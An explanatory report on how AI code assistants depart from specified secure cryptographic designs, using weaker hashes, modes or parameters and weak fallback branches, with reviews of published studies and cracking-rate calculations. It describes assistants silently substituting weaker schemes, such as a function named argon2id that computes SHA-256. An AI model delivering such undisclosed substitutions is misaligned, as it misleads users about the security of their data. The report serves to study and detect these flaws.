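# Weaker cryptography in AI-generated code when a secure design was specified

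## What a secure design specifies and how code can fall short of it

Code assistants are AI systems that write software from requests in ordinary language. Programmers use them for cryptographic tasks such as storing passwords, turning a password into an encryption key, and encrypting files. Sometimes the programmer names the method to use and the assistant writes a weaker one, such as an outdated way of running a cipher or a hash function far too fast to protect passwords. Users can still log in and open encrypted files, and the code passes the usual functional tests, which check outputs on chosen inputs. The weakness shows only when someone attacks the data, and it may go unnoticed even then.

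A *specified design* is a request that names the scheme to use and possibly its parameters. A *substitution* occurs when the code delivered uses a different scheme, mode, parameter or construction. Recognizing a substitution requires a little knowledge of cryptography, nearly all of which is involved in this request: "encrypt this file with AES-256-GCM under a key derived from a password with Argon2id".

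### From a password to a key

Cryptographers call their basic building blocks *primitives*. One primitive is the hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length, the hash, from which nobody can feasibly recover the input. MD5, SHA-256 and SHA-512 are *fast hashes*, general-purpose functions designed to be quick to compute. Speed is useful when, for example, a software company publishes the SHA-256 hash of an installer so that customers can check that their download arrived unaltered.

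A website can store hashes instead of passwords and check a login by hashing what the user typed. A thief who copies the table cannot reverse the hashes but can hash guesses and compare, and people pick guessable passwords. A fast hash function is therefore a poor choice for passwords, because it speeds up the guessing. Wetzels (2016) describes the defences developed in response in *Open Sesame The Password Hashing Competition and Argon2*. One is the *salt*, a random value that the site stores with each hash and mixes into the computation. Without salts, two customers who both chose "sunshine7" have the same hash, and an attacker can hash a dictionary once and look up the results in every stolen table. With 16-byte salts, the attacker would need a separate lookup table for each of 2^128 possible values.

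A salt does little to slow down guesses against a single account, so a site needs a *password hash*, a deliberately slow, salted function such as Argon2id, scrypt, bcrypt or PBKDF2. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the US standards agency, describe such a function as taking a password, a salt and a cost factor, and give its purpose as making each guess take more resources for an attacker who holds the stolen file. In PBKDF2, the cost factor, or *work factor*, is the number of times a fast computation is repeated, so a setting of 600,000 means 600,000 rounds for every guess. However, PBKDF2 needs so little memory that graphics cards and custom chips run it efficiently, as Wetzels points out. Argon2id fills a large area of memory and reads from it repeatedly, so its work factor has a memory setting as well as a number of passes. Cryptographers call such functions *memory-hard*.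 SC Media's *Argon2id password hashing neutralizes GPU advantage in cracking attempts* (2026) reports a test on current cracking hardware in which Argon2id ran about 451 million times slower than SHA-256.

In source code, this gap comes down to a few lines. *Use of an inappropriate cryptographic hashing algorithm on passwords*, a page in GitHub's documentation for a static analyser (a tool that searches source code for flaws without running it), shows two versions of the same function. One hashes the password with SHA-512, while the other uses Argon2 with a fresh salt. Both then check a later login against the stored hash. GitHub marks the SHA-512 version as bad. SHA-512's longer output does not make up for its speed, which lets a thief test password guesses quickly.

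A *key derivation function* turns a password or other secret into a cryptographic key. AES-256, the cipher in the example request, needs a key of exactly 32 bytes, and hardly anyone can remember 32 random bytes. NIST has a standard for deriving keys from passwords to protect stored data. The same function can often be used for both key derivation and password hashing. Argon2id, for example, serves as a password hash when a site stores its output, and as a key derivation function when a program feeds the output to a cipher. *Argon2 Memory-Hard Function for Password Hashing and Proof-of-Work Applications*, the specification by Biryukov, Dinu and colleagues, suggests 6 GiB of memory for hard-drive encryption, which takes about three seconds on two processor cores. The owner waits those three seconds once, but a thief without the password has to do a similar amount of computation for every guess.

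Experts differ on how much memory password hashing should use. Biryukov and colleagues recommend 2 GiB with one pass, or 64 MiB with three passes where memory is short. Whited (2026), in *Best practices for SASL password hashing and storage*, a working draft for an internet standards body, sets a minimum of 2 GiB with two passes. A programmer who requests 64 MiB therefore follows Biryukov and colleagues but falls short of Whited's minimum. This disagreement matters little for identifying substitutions, because the code is judged against the request. If the programmer requests 64 MiB, code that uses that amount is faithful even if the setting is considered too weak, and code that uses 16 MiB without saying so has made a substitution.

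### From a key to an encrypted file

A *cipher* scrambles data with a key so that only someone with the right key can unscramble it. The cipher AES works on blocks of 16 bytes, and nearly every file is longer than that, so a program also needs a rule for handling many blocks. This rule is called the *mode*, which NIST's *Block Cipher Techniques* defines as a method that uses a block cipher to provide a service such as confidentiality or authentication.

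The simplest mode, ECB (Electronic Codebook), encrypts each block of data separately. Suppose a payroll file stores each employee's salary in its own block. Two employees with the same salary then have identical encrypted blocks, so anyone who sees the file can tell that they earn the same, even without the key. NIST noted in its 2022 *Announcement of Proposal to Revise Special Publication 800-38A* that the US vulnerability database treats ECB encryption of confidential data as a severe flaw. NIST (2023) then decided to limit its approval of ECB to uses that its other standards specifically allow.

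CBC (Cipher Block Chaining) mixes each block with the encrypted block before it, and starts the chain with a random value, so repeated blocks no longer show. But CBC is malleable, which means that someone without the key can alter the encrypted file and predict how its contents will change. For example, suppose a payment order begins "PAY 100". The digits 1 and 9 differ by a single bit in the standard character code. The random starting value is usually stored unencrypted at the start of the file, and flipping the matching bit in it makes the order decrypt to "PAY 900" with everything else intact. NIST cites researchers who altered CBC-encrypted program files so that the decrypted programs let an attacker run code of their choice.

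CBC lacks *message authentication*. A message authentication code is a short tag that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. The recipient recomputes the tag, and if even one bit of the payment order has changed, the tags won't match and the program rejects the file. Programmers can add such a code to CBC themselves, but they have often done it incorrectly, and NIST recounts that a series of practical attacks led experts to recommend modes with authentication built in. *Authenticated encryption* hides a message and also detects any change to it. GCM (Galois/Counter Mode), which Dworkin (2006) set out for NIST in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, does this for AES. Preuß Mattsson, in *Collision Attacks on Galois/Counter Mode (GCM)*, calls AES-GCM the most widely used algorithm of its kind in the world. ChaCha20-Poly1305 also provides authenticated encryption.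 NIST (2026) plans to require authenticated encryption in its next guidance on TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic.

GCM requires a *nonce* for each encryption, a value that a program must use only once with a given key. A messaging program could number its messages and use those numbers as nonces. Repeating a nonce can severely compromise both secrecy and integrity, as Gueron warns in a draft on extending AES-GCM. The receiving end does not catch the mistake, because only the encrypting side is responsible for keeping nonces distinct. McGrew states explicitly in an older internet draft that decryption does not need to check this.

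Salts, many nonces and most keys that do not come from passwords depend on *secure randomness*, values that an attacker cannot predict. The random-number functions used for games and simulations are unsuitable. For example, if a program starts such a generator from the clock in whole seconds, an attacker who knows the day can easily try all 86,400 possible starting points. Operating systems provide a cryptographically secure generator, and Whited recommends using one for salts.

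### Five departures from one request

A program that faithfully implements the example request first generates a new random 16-byte salt. It uses Argon2id to derive a 32-byte AES key from the password and salt. It then generates a random 12-byte nonce and encrypts the file with AES-GCM, which also produces a tag. The salt, nonce and tag are not secret, so the program writes them to the output with the encrypted contents. To open the file, it reads the salt back, derives the key again, and releases the contents only if the tag matches. Code can depart from this in five ways.

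The most direct way for code to fall short of the design is to use another primitive. The program might hash the password with SHA-256 and use the result as the key. SHA-256 produces the 32 bytes that AES-256 needs, and AES accepts any 32 bytes as a key, so encryption and decryption still work, but a thief can test password guesses much faster. Using AES in CBC mode instead of GCM is also a substitution of this kind, as is using PBKDF2 instead of Argon2id, though a well-tuned PBKDF2 weakens the design far less than SHA-256 does.

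Code can use the named algorithm but weaken its protection by setting the parameters too low. Biryukov and colleagues allow Argon2id to run with as little as 8 KiB of memory per parallel lane, so a call with four lanes and 32 KiB is valid, even though it uses 1/2,048 of the memory in the 64 MiB setting. The specification's own worked examples use 32 KiB, which is fine for checking an implementation but far too little for protecting a password. The example request gives no numbers, so strictly, a low setting doesn't contradict it. Calling a low setting a substitution assumes that a person who asks for Argon2id by name expects something near the recommended settings. On that assumption, the label seems right for 32 KiB but is much less certain for 48 MiB. Specifying the parameters in the request removes this doubt.

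A program can also use the right algorithms but combine them insecurely. It might encrypt with AES-GCM but discard the tag, or decrypt without checking it, which leaves the encryption unauthenticated and as malleable as CBC. Or it might hardcode the same nonce for every file. These errors are examples of *misuse*, which means calling a cryptographic library in a way that breaks its security. How much harm a fixed nonce does depends on the rest of the program. If each file gets a fresh salt, Argon2id produces a new key each time, so the program never uses the nonce twice with the same key. If the salt is fixed as well, the same password always gives the same key, and encrypting a second file with that password reuses both the key and the nonce, which AES-GCM doesn't allow. A reviewer therefore has to check how the program chooses its salt to tell whether a fixed nonce is harmful.

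Code can also fall short of the design by using a home-made version of the named algorithm, written for the occasion instead of called from a vetted library. Argon2id fills memory with 1,024-byte blocks, computes each one from its predecessor and another block that an indexing rule selects, and compresses them with a modified piece of the hash function BLAKE2b. An imitation might loop SHA-256 over the password a few thousand times, which is slower than a single hash but needs almost no memory. A real attempt at the full algorithm can fail more subtly, through an error in the indexing rule or running times that leak information about the secret. Biryukov and colleagues publish inputs with their correct outputs, so the code can be checked with a *known-answer test*, which runs it on a fixed input and compares the result with the published output. This test would catch the imitation immediately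 but would not detect leaky timing.

The last departure sits in a fallback branch, which runs a weaker scheme when a library is missing. In Python it can look like this:

```python
import hashlib

try:
    from argon2.low_level import hash_secret_raw, Type

    def derive_key(password, salt):
        return hash_secret_raw(password, salt, time_cost=3,
                               memory_cost=65536, parallelism=4,
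                               hash_len=32, type=Type.ID)
except ImportError:
    def derive_key(password, salt):
        return hashlib.sha256(salt + password).digest()
```

The upper half of the code uses Argon2 with 64 MiB of memory and three passes, as the user requested. On a machine without the Argon2 library, the lower half runs instead and returns a single SHA-256 hash. If the programmer has the library and the server doesn't, the server will always use the weak branch, which the programmer will never have run. The only visible symptom is that a file encrypted on one machine will not open on the other. A safe program would stop with an error message naming the library to install.

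### Silent and disclosed substitution

A substitution is *disclosed* if the user is told that the code differs from the request, and *silent* otherwise. A comment reading "derive the key with PBKDF2" is accurate, but a user who asked for Argon2id may miss it, or may take it for a detail of how Argon2id works. A sentence in the reply such as "I used PBKDF2 because the Argon2 library was not available" makes the change clear. Some cases are harder to classify, such as a warning that appears in a log file only after the fallback branch has run. By then the weak key is protecting real data, so the disclosure comes too late to be of much use.

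The word "silent" describes what the user received, whatever the assistant intended. The user is in the same position whether the assistant mixed up two library calls or swapped the scheme to get past an installation error.

Three cases test the definition. In the first, the user asks for Argon2id, but the assistant delivers PBKDF2 because the software has to use government-approved algorithms. NIST recommends choosing a password hashing scheme from its approved list, which has long meant PBKDF2. NIST (2023) decided to approve a memory-hard function as well, but had not begun the draft when it last updated the notice, in February 2025. Whited recommends PBKDF2 for new password storage only where software must comply with FIPS 140, the US federal standard for cryptographic modules, and then with at least 600,000 rounds. Delivering PBKDF2 here is still a substitution, but a good reason makes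 it defensible. Disclosing the reason lets the user judge it, since the rule may not apply to this product or the user may never have known of it. If the request itself demands both Argon2id and only approved algorithms, no code can satisfy it, and the assistant ought to say so before choosing.

A stronger scheme than the one requested is also a substitution, and the user needs to be told about it. Gueron (2019), in *AES-GCM-SIV*, describes a relative of AES-GCM that tolerates repeated nonces but encrypts at roughly two-thirds of the speed. An assistant that uses it in place of AES-GCM arguably helps the user, but a colleague whose program expects AES-GCM cannot open the resulting file. Similarly, raising Argon2id's memory setting from 64 MiB to 2 GiB improves security on a large server but causes a crash on a small one. Neither change weakens the cryptography, so a study that counts every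 mismatch as a security failure will overstate the problem.

The function named `argon2id` that computes SHA-256 is the clearest of the three cases. It is a silent substitution, and worse than an unlabelled one because anyone who reads a call to it would assume that the code uses Argon2id. A researcher who searches generated programs for the word "argon2" will also count it as compliant, although compliance depends on what the function computes. A prominent notice such as "placeholder, replace before use" would make it a disclosed substitution, though a badly named one.

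### What the request specified

Whether weak code counts as a substitution depends on the prompt, and researchers have tested code assistants under three conditions. The prompt may contain no security requirement, as in "write a function that encrypts a file with a password". It may include a general request for security, such as "make it secure" or "follow best practice". Or it may name the design, as the example request does. Suppose the assistant uses SHA-256 for key derivation in all three cases. In the first case, the result shows a poor default. In the second, it shows that the general request was not enough to get a better choice. The result is a substitution only in the third case, where the prompt named Argon2id and the assistant used something else.

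Some requests specify only part of a secure design. "Use AES" doesn't specify a mode, so ECB would be a bad choice but wouldn't contradict the request. "Use AES-GCM" specifies the mode but relies on the programmer to handle the nonce properly.

Most studies of AI-written code use prompts that specify nothing or ask only for security in general. Their failure rates do not carry over to prompts that name a design, where the true rates could be higher or lower. Naming the scheme should help because the assistant no longer has to choose one. But it can also require a less familiar library with more settings to get wrong, so an assistant that would have written a simple PBKDF2 call correctly may make mistakes with Argon2id.

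The way researchers record flaws also makes it hard to tell whether code fell short of a specified design. *From Vulnerabilities to Remediation* (Basic and Giaretta, 2026) reviews 21 studies of vulnerabilities in AI-written code and groups the findings into ten categories of its own. Within each category it lists, where a study gave them, the flaws' numbers in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws. Eleven of the studies reported cryptographic flaws, including risky algorithms, missing salts, reused nonces and weak random-number generators. The review doesn't compare rates across studies because the tasks, datasets and set-ups differ too much. The catalogue numbers classify the code and not the request, so a program that stores passwords with MD5 gets the same entry whether the user asked for "a login page" or for Argon2id with 64 MiB of memory.

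## Password storage: a fast hash where a slow one was needed

A short calculation of how long a thief would need to recover a password from a stolen table shows how much protection a site loses by using a fast hash instead of a password hash.

### How long a stolen hash holds out

Suppose a user's password has eight characters, each picked at random from the 26 lower-case letters and 10 digits. There are 36^8 such passwords, or 2,821,109,907,456. A thief who tries every one of them is certain to find the password, and the search takes

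time = number of candidates ÷ guesses per second

at most. On average the right password turns up about halfway through.

The guessing rate depends on the hash function and the hardware. The benchmark mode in Hashcat, a widely used cracking program, measures it. *Do AI GPUs Make Password Cracking Faster?*, by Specops, a company that sells password-security software, gives Hashcat rates for the Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card. One card computes about 27.7 billion SHA-256 hashes a second, so the whole search takes 2.82 trillion ÷ 27.7 billion, or 102 seconds. The thief needs no special equipment. Specops found the gaming card faster at this work than two AI accelerators that cost about ten times as much.

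The published bcrypt rate for the same card is 304,800 guesses a second, but Hashcat measures bcrypt at cost 5, which Specops' *Cracking bcrypt* calls no longer a reasonable expectation for real systems. The cost setting is an exponent, so cost 5 means 2^5 = 32 rounds of computation and cost 12 means 2^12 = 4,096. Cost 12 therefore takes 128 times as much work per guess, which lowers the rate to about 2,381 a second and lengthens the search to 37.5 years. This scaling holds up in practice. In *RTX 5090 Bcrypt speeds* on the Hashcat forum, maxdha (2025) reported about 9,900 guesses a second per card against a real cost-10 hash, slightly more than the cost-5 benchmark divided by 32.

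| Stored with | Guesses per second, one RTX 5090 | Time to try all 36^8 passwords |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 | 27.7 billion | 102 seconds |
| bcrypt, cost 5 | 304,800 | 107 days |
| bcrypt, cost 10 | 9,525 | 9.4 years |
| bcrypt, cost 12 | 2,381 | 37.5 years |

Switching from bcrypt at cost 12 to SHA-256 therefore makes guessing about 11.6 million times faster.

Renting a machine with eight of these cards costs around $5 an hour, according to Specops. At that price, the full SHA-256 search costs about two cents, while the bcrypt search at cost factor 12 would take 4.7 years and cost more than $200,000. Graphics cards are even slower against Argon2id. CyberInsider's *Argon2 algorithm dramatically slows password cracking by high end GPUs* reports that the RTX 5090 system in the Specops test made 490 Argon2id guesses a second. MyChesCo's *Specops Finds Low-Cost CPU Outruns GPU Rig on Argon2*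 reports that the system had eight cards and that an ordinary server processor was faster, at 730 guesses a second. At 490 guesses a second, the eight-character search would take about 182 years, though a different memory setting would change the figure.

A slow hash also slows the site down, but far less than it slows an attacker. Specops hashed 750,000 passwords at cost factor 12 on a workstation in 1.2 hours, or under 6 milliseconds each. At cost factor 14, the same job took nearly five hours.

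Few people choose random passwords, and thieves try the likely ones first. One graphics card can test a list of ten million common passwords against a single SHA-256 hash in less than a millisecond, and against a single bcrypt hash at cost 12 in about 70 minutes. A user whose password is "sunshine7" is at risk either way, but bcrypt protects the rest of the table. If the site has a million accounts, each with its own salt, testing the list against all of them takes six minutes with SHA-256 and about 133 years with bcrypt, so bcrypt gives most users time to change their passwords after a breach.

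### What models write when nobody names a scheme

Recent models seem to choose a slow hash by default. In *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance*, Rashidi (2026) compared code from nine open-weight models with Stack Overflow answers on 31 security-related programming tasks. Each model received an ordinary developer's request that didn't mention security, plus a fixed instruction to return one complete piece of code. Rashidi then searched Stack Overflow for each task and kept the largest code block from every answer with a positive score. This gave 411 model samples and 117 human ones.

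Rashidi then ran pattern searches over the code. A search for the name of a password hash, such as bcrypt, scrypt, Argon2 or PBKDF2, matched 100% of the model samples for password storage and 17% of the human ones. Rashidi's explanation is that highly voted answers are often old, while the models have also learned from newer guidance.

The 17% represents one of six usable human answers, all for the Python version of the task. Rashidi's search found none for the JavaScript and Go versions. A sample that small is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 64%. The model figure comes from a larger sample of 41, with 15 in Python, 14 in JavaScript and 12 in Go. All 41 succeeded, which would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7% if the samples were independent. They are not fully independent, because a handful of models wrote them all. Two of the nine models together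 supplied only five of the study's 411 samples.

The human answers are also shorter than the model answers, averaging 552 characters against 1,801 across all tasks, because people on Stack Overflow usually post a fragment that fits into a larger program. A fragment without a salt may come from a program that adds one elsewhere.

Rashidi is also somewhat unclear about what counts as weak. In the main text, the search for weak hashes covers only bare MD5 and SHA-1. The appendix adds plain SHA-256 for Python but not for JavaScript or Go. One of the six human answers matched the weak pattern and one matched the strong pattern, so at least four matched neither. Some of those may well use SHA-256 or another fast hash that the search missed, but the published rates don't show whether any do.

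This gap affects the model results less, because a program that used only SHA-256 would have failed the search for a strong hash, and no program failed it. But a search for names doesn't check how a program uses them. It would count a program with a SHA-256 fallback branch as strong, and in JavaScript or Go the branch would not count as weak either. Bcrypt at cost 5 would score the same as bcrypt at cost 12. Rashidi acknowledges the general problem and claims only that the patterns are present, and the JavaScript and Go answers printed in the paper do set bcrypt's cost to 12. We can fairly conclude that these models choose the right family of functions, but the study doesn't establish whether they call them properly.

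### Repairing an MD5 password store

Rashidi also gave models insecure code and told them to fix it, as a developer might after a warning from a security tool. Seven models returned 131 repairs of 21 short programs, each of which had one well-known flaw. A repair counted as successful only if it removed the insecure pattern and included the expected secure one, and 77% did. Another 16% removed the insecure pattern without adding the secure one, which Rashidi calls a partial fix. The remaining 7% or so still contained the original flaw.

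Three of the programs stored passwords with MD5. The models repaired the Python version in six of seven attempts, but the other two in only four and three. Overall, they succeeded in 13 of 21 attempts (62%), below the average for all flaws. Only the Python result fits Rashidi's discussion, which lists password hashing among the easier repairs on the grounds that there is one obvious replacement.

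Rashidi's example of a partial fix deletes the MD5 call and leaves the password in plain text, so a scanner that searches for MD5 would report the program as clean. Replacing MD5 with SHA-256 would probably be grouped with this repair, because it also removes the MD5 call without adding a password hash. The switch does little to protect passwords, though it looks like an improvement to anyone who knows that MD5 is broken. The RTX 5090 can make 219.5 billion MD5 guesses a second, and moving to SHA-256 slows the thief by a factor of about eight.

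Some of the failures may be false alarms, because a sound repair would also count as partial if it used a library that Rashidi's pattern didn't anticipate. With seven attempts per program, one or two such cases would change the rate considerably.

The repair task is closer to a general request for security than to a specified design, because the model was told to fix the vulnerability but not how. The same kind of model that used a password hash in every new program failed to add one to existing code in more than a third of attempts. This may be because a repair has to fit the surrounding program. A stored bcrypt hash has a different format from an MD5 hash, and checking a login requires a different call. Rashidi did not test this explanation.

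### Older tools and SHA-256

In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) report less favourable results for older tools. They tested seven products, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Google Gemini and Amazon CodeWhisperer. They gave each one 81 requests for Python code from LLMSecEval, a public set of prompts designed around common software flaws, and collected 567 programs. Several of these models date from 2024 and are well behind current ones.

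Morkonda and colleagues found 210 cases of poorly protected credentials. Most involved plain-text passwords, either in storage or during login checks. Many programs that hashed passwords left out the salt unless the prompt asked for one. None of the tools used MD5 or a similarly outdated hash, but many used SHA-256 for passwords.

Neither study found MD5 in the model code, but they differ on what replaced it. The age of the models probably explains some of the difference, and the prompts may explain some too. Eight of the 81 prompts were designed to test the protection of credentials, and all eight required hashing. One of them describes a registration form that hashes the password and generates a random salt, which is then "appended to the hashed password" and stored. The prompt names no hash function, so salted SHA-256 satisfies it. Read literally, the prompt doesn't require the salt to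 be mixed into the hash. A program could follow the wording by hashing the password alone and storing a random value next to it, but the salt would then add no protection.

Some of the eight prompts did name bcrypt, and using SHA-256 for those would be a substitution. But Morkonda and colleagues discuss the SHA-256 programs as a group, without counting them or separating the prompts that named bcrypt from those that only required hashing. Their results therefore show that these tools often made a poor choice when the prompt left the function open, but not how often they ignored a function the prompt had named. The observation about salts is more useful here because it suggests that the tools tended to include a protective feature when the prompt mentioned it and to leave it out otherwise.

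Morkonda and colleagues found the 210 cases using GPT-4o, one of the tools under test, although they checked the findings by hand and removed duplicates. GPT-4o examined all 567 programs, including many whose prompts never mentioned hashing. In one published example, the prompt described a page for changing an email address, and Perplexity's code compared passwords in plain text. A case like that reflects a poor default, since the prompt didn't ask for a hash.

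### From a plain request to a security standard

In *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code*, Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked current coding tools to build the same small login system under four increasingly demanding kinds of prompt. They tested Google Antigravity, Cursor, OpenAI Codex and GitHub Copilot, running Copilot with two different Claude models. Every version had to use Flask, a Python framework for web applications, and store its users in a small database.

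The *basic prompt* described the pages and the database table and called for something "production-ready", without mentioning security. The *secure prompt* was the same, but with "clean" changed to "secure and clean". The *NIST-based prompt* added a long list of guidelines. Singh and colleagues had used NotebookLM, a Google tool for working with documents, to extract these from NIST's authentication rules. One guideline was "Store passwords using a salted hash (e.g., Argon2, PBKDF2) with a work factor." In *reprompting*, the researchers gave the tool the guidelines and told it to review its earlier code, list which guidelines were complete, partial or missing, and fill the gaps.

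Singh and colleagues read the resulting source code by hand and also attacked the running applications. They recorded these methods of password storage:

| Tool | Basic | Secure | NIST-based | Reprompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antigravity (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Werkzeug | Werkzeug | PBKDF2 | Werkzeug |
| Cursor (free tier) | Werkzeug | Werkzeug | Argon2id | Argon2id |
| Copilot (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | SHA | PBKDF2 | PBKDF2 | PBKDF2 |
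| Copilot (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | PBKDF2 | PBKDF2 | Argon2id | Argon2id |
| Codex (GPT 5.3) | Werkzeug | Werkzeug | scrypt | scrypt |

Werkzeug, a library that Flask depends on, includes a function that hashes a password with a slow scheme, creating the salt and setting the work factor automatically. Singh and colleagues counted this function as a strong method.

The only fast hash in the table comes from Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.5 under the basic prompt. With the word "secure" added, the same tool used PBKDF2, and the other four used the same methods as before. The added word may not have caused the change. The table has one result for each combination of tool and prompt, and a model can give different answers to the same prompt, so repeating the basic prompt might also have produced PBKDF2.

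The NIST-based prompt had a broader effect, with all five tools now naming their scheme explicitly and two moving to Argon2id. It is less clear whether each change made the passwords safer. Antigravity's move from the Werkzeug function to PBKDF2 may have weakened its hashing slightly, because recent releases of Werkzeug default to scrypt, which is memory-hard. Reprompting did not further improve the choice of scheme, and Antigravity's version used the Werkzeug function again.

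Singh and colleagues argue that a comprehensive defence requires reprompting, which is plausible for the login system as a whole. None of the five applications built from the basic prompt locked an account after repeated failed logins, while all five did after reprompting. Password hashing is an exception, because four of the five tools got the scheme right without guidance and all five did under the secure prompt.

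Singh and colleagues found that only two of the 20 applications generated a salt explicitly, and only two explicitly set a work factor, although the NIST-based prompt had asked for one. They describe explicit salt generation as a persistent weakness of some tools. That criticism seems too harsh, because password-hashing libraries commonly create a random salt and apply a default work factor without extra code, and handling the salt by hand gives a programmer another chance to make a mistake. But when the code omits these settings, the strength of the hash depends on the library's defaults, which a reviewer then has to look up.

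None of the four prompts fully specified a design. The basic prompt had no security requirement, and the secure prompt had only a general one. The NIST-based prompt came closest, but it introduced its two example algorithms with "e.g.", which left the choice open. Codex's use of scrypt, which was not one of the examples, is therefore a legitimate reading of the prompt and not a substitution.

### Developers who planned before coding

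Human developers have also done poorly at this task. In *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen*, Hallett, Patnaik and colleagues (2021) recruited 138 developers online and asked them to write code that stores a password. They told 61 of them to write a specification first, in any form from mathematical notation to informal notes, and let the other 77 start coding straight away. Nobody gave the developers a scheme to follow, so the specifications were their own plans and the experiment tests whether thinking ahead helps.

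Telling developers to plan helped a little. Hallett and colleagues scored each answer out of 7, with points for features such as hashing, salting and a high iteration count. The developers told to plan averaged 1.03 and the others 0.47. This difference is statistically significant but small, and most people in both groups scored zero. Of the developers not told to plan, 43 said afterwards that they had written a plan anyway. When Hallett and colleagues counted these 43 as planners, the difference was no longer significant. They suspect that some of the 43 wrote their plans after the code, once they saw the question about planning.

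Of the 138 developers, 38% hashed the password, 14% salted it, and two reached a score of 6, the threshold for best practice. In the answers that named a method, fast hashes appeared 18 times, seven of them SHA-256, while the slow hashes bcrypt, PBKDF2 and Argon2 appeared 11 times in total. One developer proposed "bcrypt or md5", although md5 is a fast hash. Others used encryption, which lets anyone with the key recover every password, or base64, which only encodes data as text and protects nothing.

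Developers' confidence was a poor predictor of their scores. One participant reported working as a software engineer for eight years and building hundreds of authentication systems for clients, but scored 3. The 36 developers who said they had consulted a standard did not score significantly higher than the rest.

The study may make developers look worse than they are. Hallett and colleagues recruited participants through a general website for research studies, and 78% of them had little or no experience with cryptography. Participants could also write pseudocode, and some wrote "hash" without naming a function, though a real program would have required them to choose one.

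The scoring system gives little weight to the difference between fast and slow hashes. SHA-256 with a random 16-byte salt earns 5 points out of 7, one each for hashing, salting, the length of the hash, the randomness of the salt and the length of the salt. Bcrypt at cost 10 earns 6, only one point more, though at the rates above an attacker can guess passwords about 2.9 million times faster against SHA-256. Any evaluation that weights every security feature equally has this problem, because a program can earn most of the points without the one feature that determines how long a stolen hash resists guessing.

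The scoring criteria come from an earlier experiment that tested the effect of asking for security. In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017) gave 20 computer science students a day to add registration and login to a social network. The ten students who got no instruction about security all stored the passwords in plain text. Of the ten told to store them securely, seven hashed them, though often with outdated methods.

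Half of the students in each group worked with Spring, a framework that includes a password hasher. This did not help the students who had not been told to think about security, because they had to find the hasher and choose to use it. Werkzeug's password hasher is also optional, yet three of the five tools that Singh and colleagues tested used it under the basic prompt.

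## Keys from passwords: two studies of generated Java code

A file encrypted with a password faces the same guessing attack as a stolen table of hashes. The file holds no hash to compare guesses with, but a thief can turn each guess into a key and try to decrypt the file. If the program used authenticated encryption, the tag matches only when the guess is right. Otherwise, a recognizable file header usually gives the right guess away. The speed of the attack depends on how the program turns the password into a key. Here are two ways to do it in Java:

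```java
// Version A: a single SHA-256 hash
byte[] keyA = MessageDigest.getInstance("SHA-256")
        .digest(password.getBytes(StandardCharsets.UTF_8));

// Version B: PBKDF2 with a random salt and 600,000 rounds
byte[] salt = new byte[16];
new SecureRandom().nextBytes(salt);
PBEKeySpec spec = new PBEKeySpec(password.toCharArray(), salt, 600_000, 256);
byte[] keyB = SecretKeyFactory.getInstance("PBKDF2WithHmacSHA256")
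        .generateSecret(spec).getEncoded();
```

Both versions produce 256-bit keys that work with AES, and nobody could tell from the keys alone which version made them. A thief can't try all 2^256 possible keys, but can try passwords instead. If the password is a six-digit PIN, version A can produce only a million keys, and an ordinary computer can try them all in under a second. In version B, each of the 600,000 rounds computes SHA-256 at least twice, so the same search takes over a million times as much computation. Version A also has no salt, so a thief can compute the keys for a dictionary of passwords in advance and try them on any file.

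### A fast check in iPhone backups

Apple made a mistake of this kind in 2016, before code assistants were common. iPhone owners can save a backup to a computer and encrypt it with a password. According to The Hacker News (2016), Apple protected these passwords with 10,000 rounds of PBKDF2 up to iOS 9, but with a single SHA-256 hash in iOS 10.

Afonin (2016), in *iOS 10*, measured the effect for Elcomsoft, which sells password-recovery software. An Intel i5 processor tried 2,400 passwords a second against an iOS 9 backup and 6 million a second against an iOS 10 backup. At those rates, testing every six-digit PIN takes about seven minutes on iOS 9 and a sixth of a second on iOS 10. Testing every eight-character password of lower-case letters and digits takes about 37 years on iOS 9 and five and a half days on iOS 10.

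Apple had not removed the slow check, although The Hacker News describes the change as a downgrade. Afonin found that iOS 10 backups contained both checks and that the old one still ran at its old speed. An attacker could ignore it and use the fast one. A reviewer who searched Apple's code for PBKDF2 would presumably have found it, just as a reviewer who searches for "argon2" finds the strong branch of a program with a weak fallback. AppleInsider's *Forensics firm says backups easier to crack in iOS 10* reports that Apple promised a fix.

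### What GPT-4 wrote in 2023

Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test of generated code for this task, described in *An Investigation into Misuse of Java Security APIs by Large Language Models*. In September 2023, they gave 48 Java programming tasks to GPT-4, then the most recent model behind ChatGPT, and collected 30 answers to each. The tasks covered five security interfaces, or sets of ready-made functions for programmers. One was Java's built-in cryptographic library, and another handled secure network connections.

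Mousavi and colleagues discarded programs that didn't compile or used the wrong interface, which left 946. About 70% of these contained at least one misuse. For 23 of the tasks, every program had at least one. Within the cryptographic library alone, the rate was 62%.

Mousavi and colleagues used CryptoGuard to find misuses in the cryptographic and network code, then checked its results by hand. CryptoGuard is a static analyser for large Java projects, introduced in *CRYPTOGUARD* (Rahaman, Xiao and colleagues, 2018). It traces backwards from a call to a cryptographic function to see where the inputs came from, and reports a misuse if, for example, the salt is a constant in the source code. The manual check mattered because CryptoGuard had found only 49% of the misuses in an earlier benchmark, although all its reports there were correct.

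Three of the 48 tasks required a key made from a password. One prompt read "Develop a Java program to derive cryptographic keys from a user's password", followed by a note to use Java's standard interfaces. None of the three named a scheme or mentioned a salt, and Mousavi and colleagues deliberately left out hints about security. They analysed 69 programs for these tasks and found misuse in 59, or 86%:

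| Misuse in key derivation | Programs out of 69 |
|---|---|
| Constant or predictable salt | 57 |
| Password written into the source code | 33 |
| Fewer than 1,000 iterations | 3 |

The salt figure is the most damaging. Java's secure random-number generator can produce a salt in two lines of code, as in version B, so there is little reason to use a fixed salt even in a short demonstration program.

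The figure for passwords is harder to interpret because the prompts mention a user's password but don't specify how the program receives it. A program that has to run on its own needs some password, and a line such as `String password = "test123"` in the code that demonstrates the function is a placeholder that most programmers would replace, though it would be a serious flaw in finished software.

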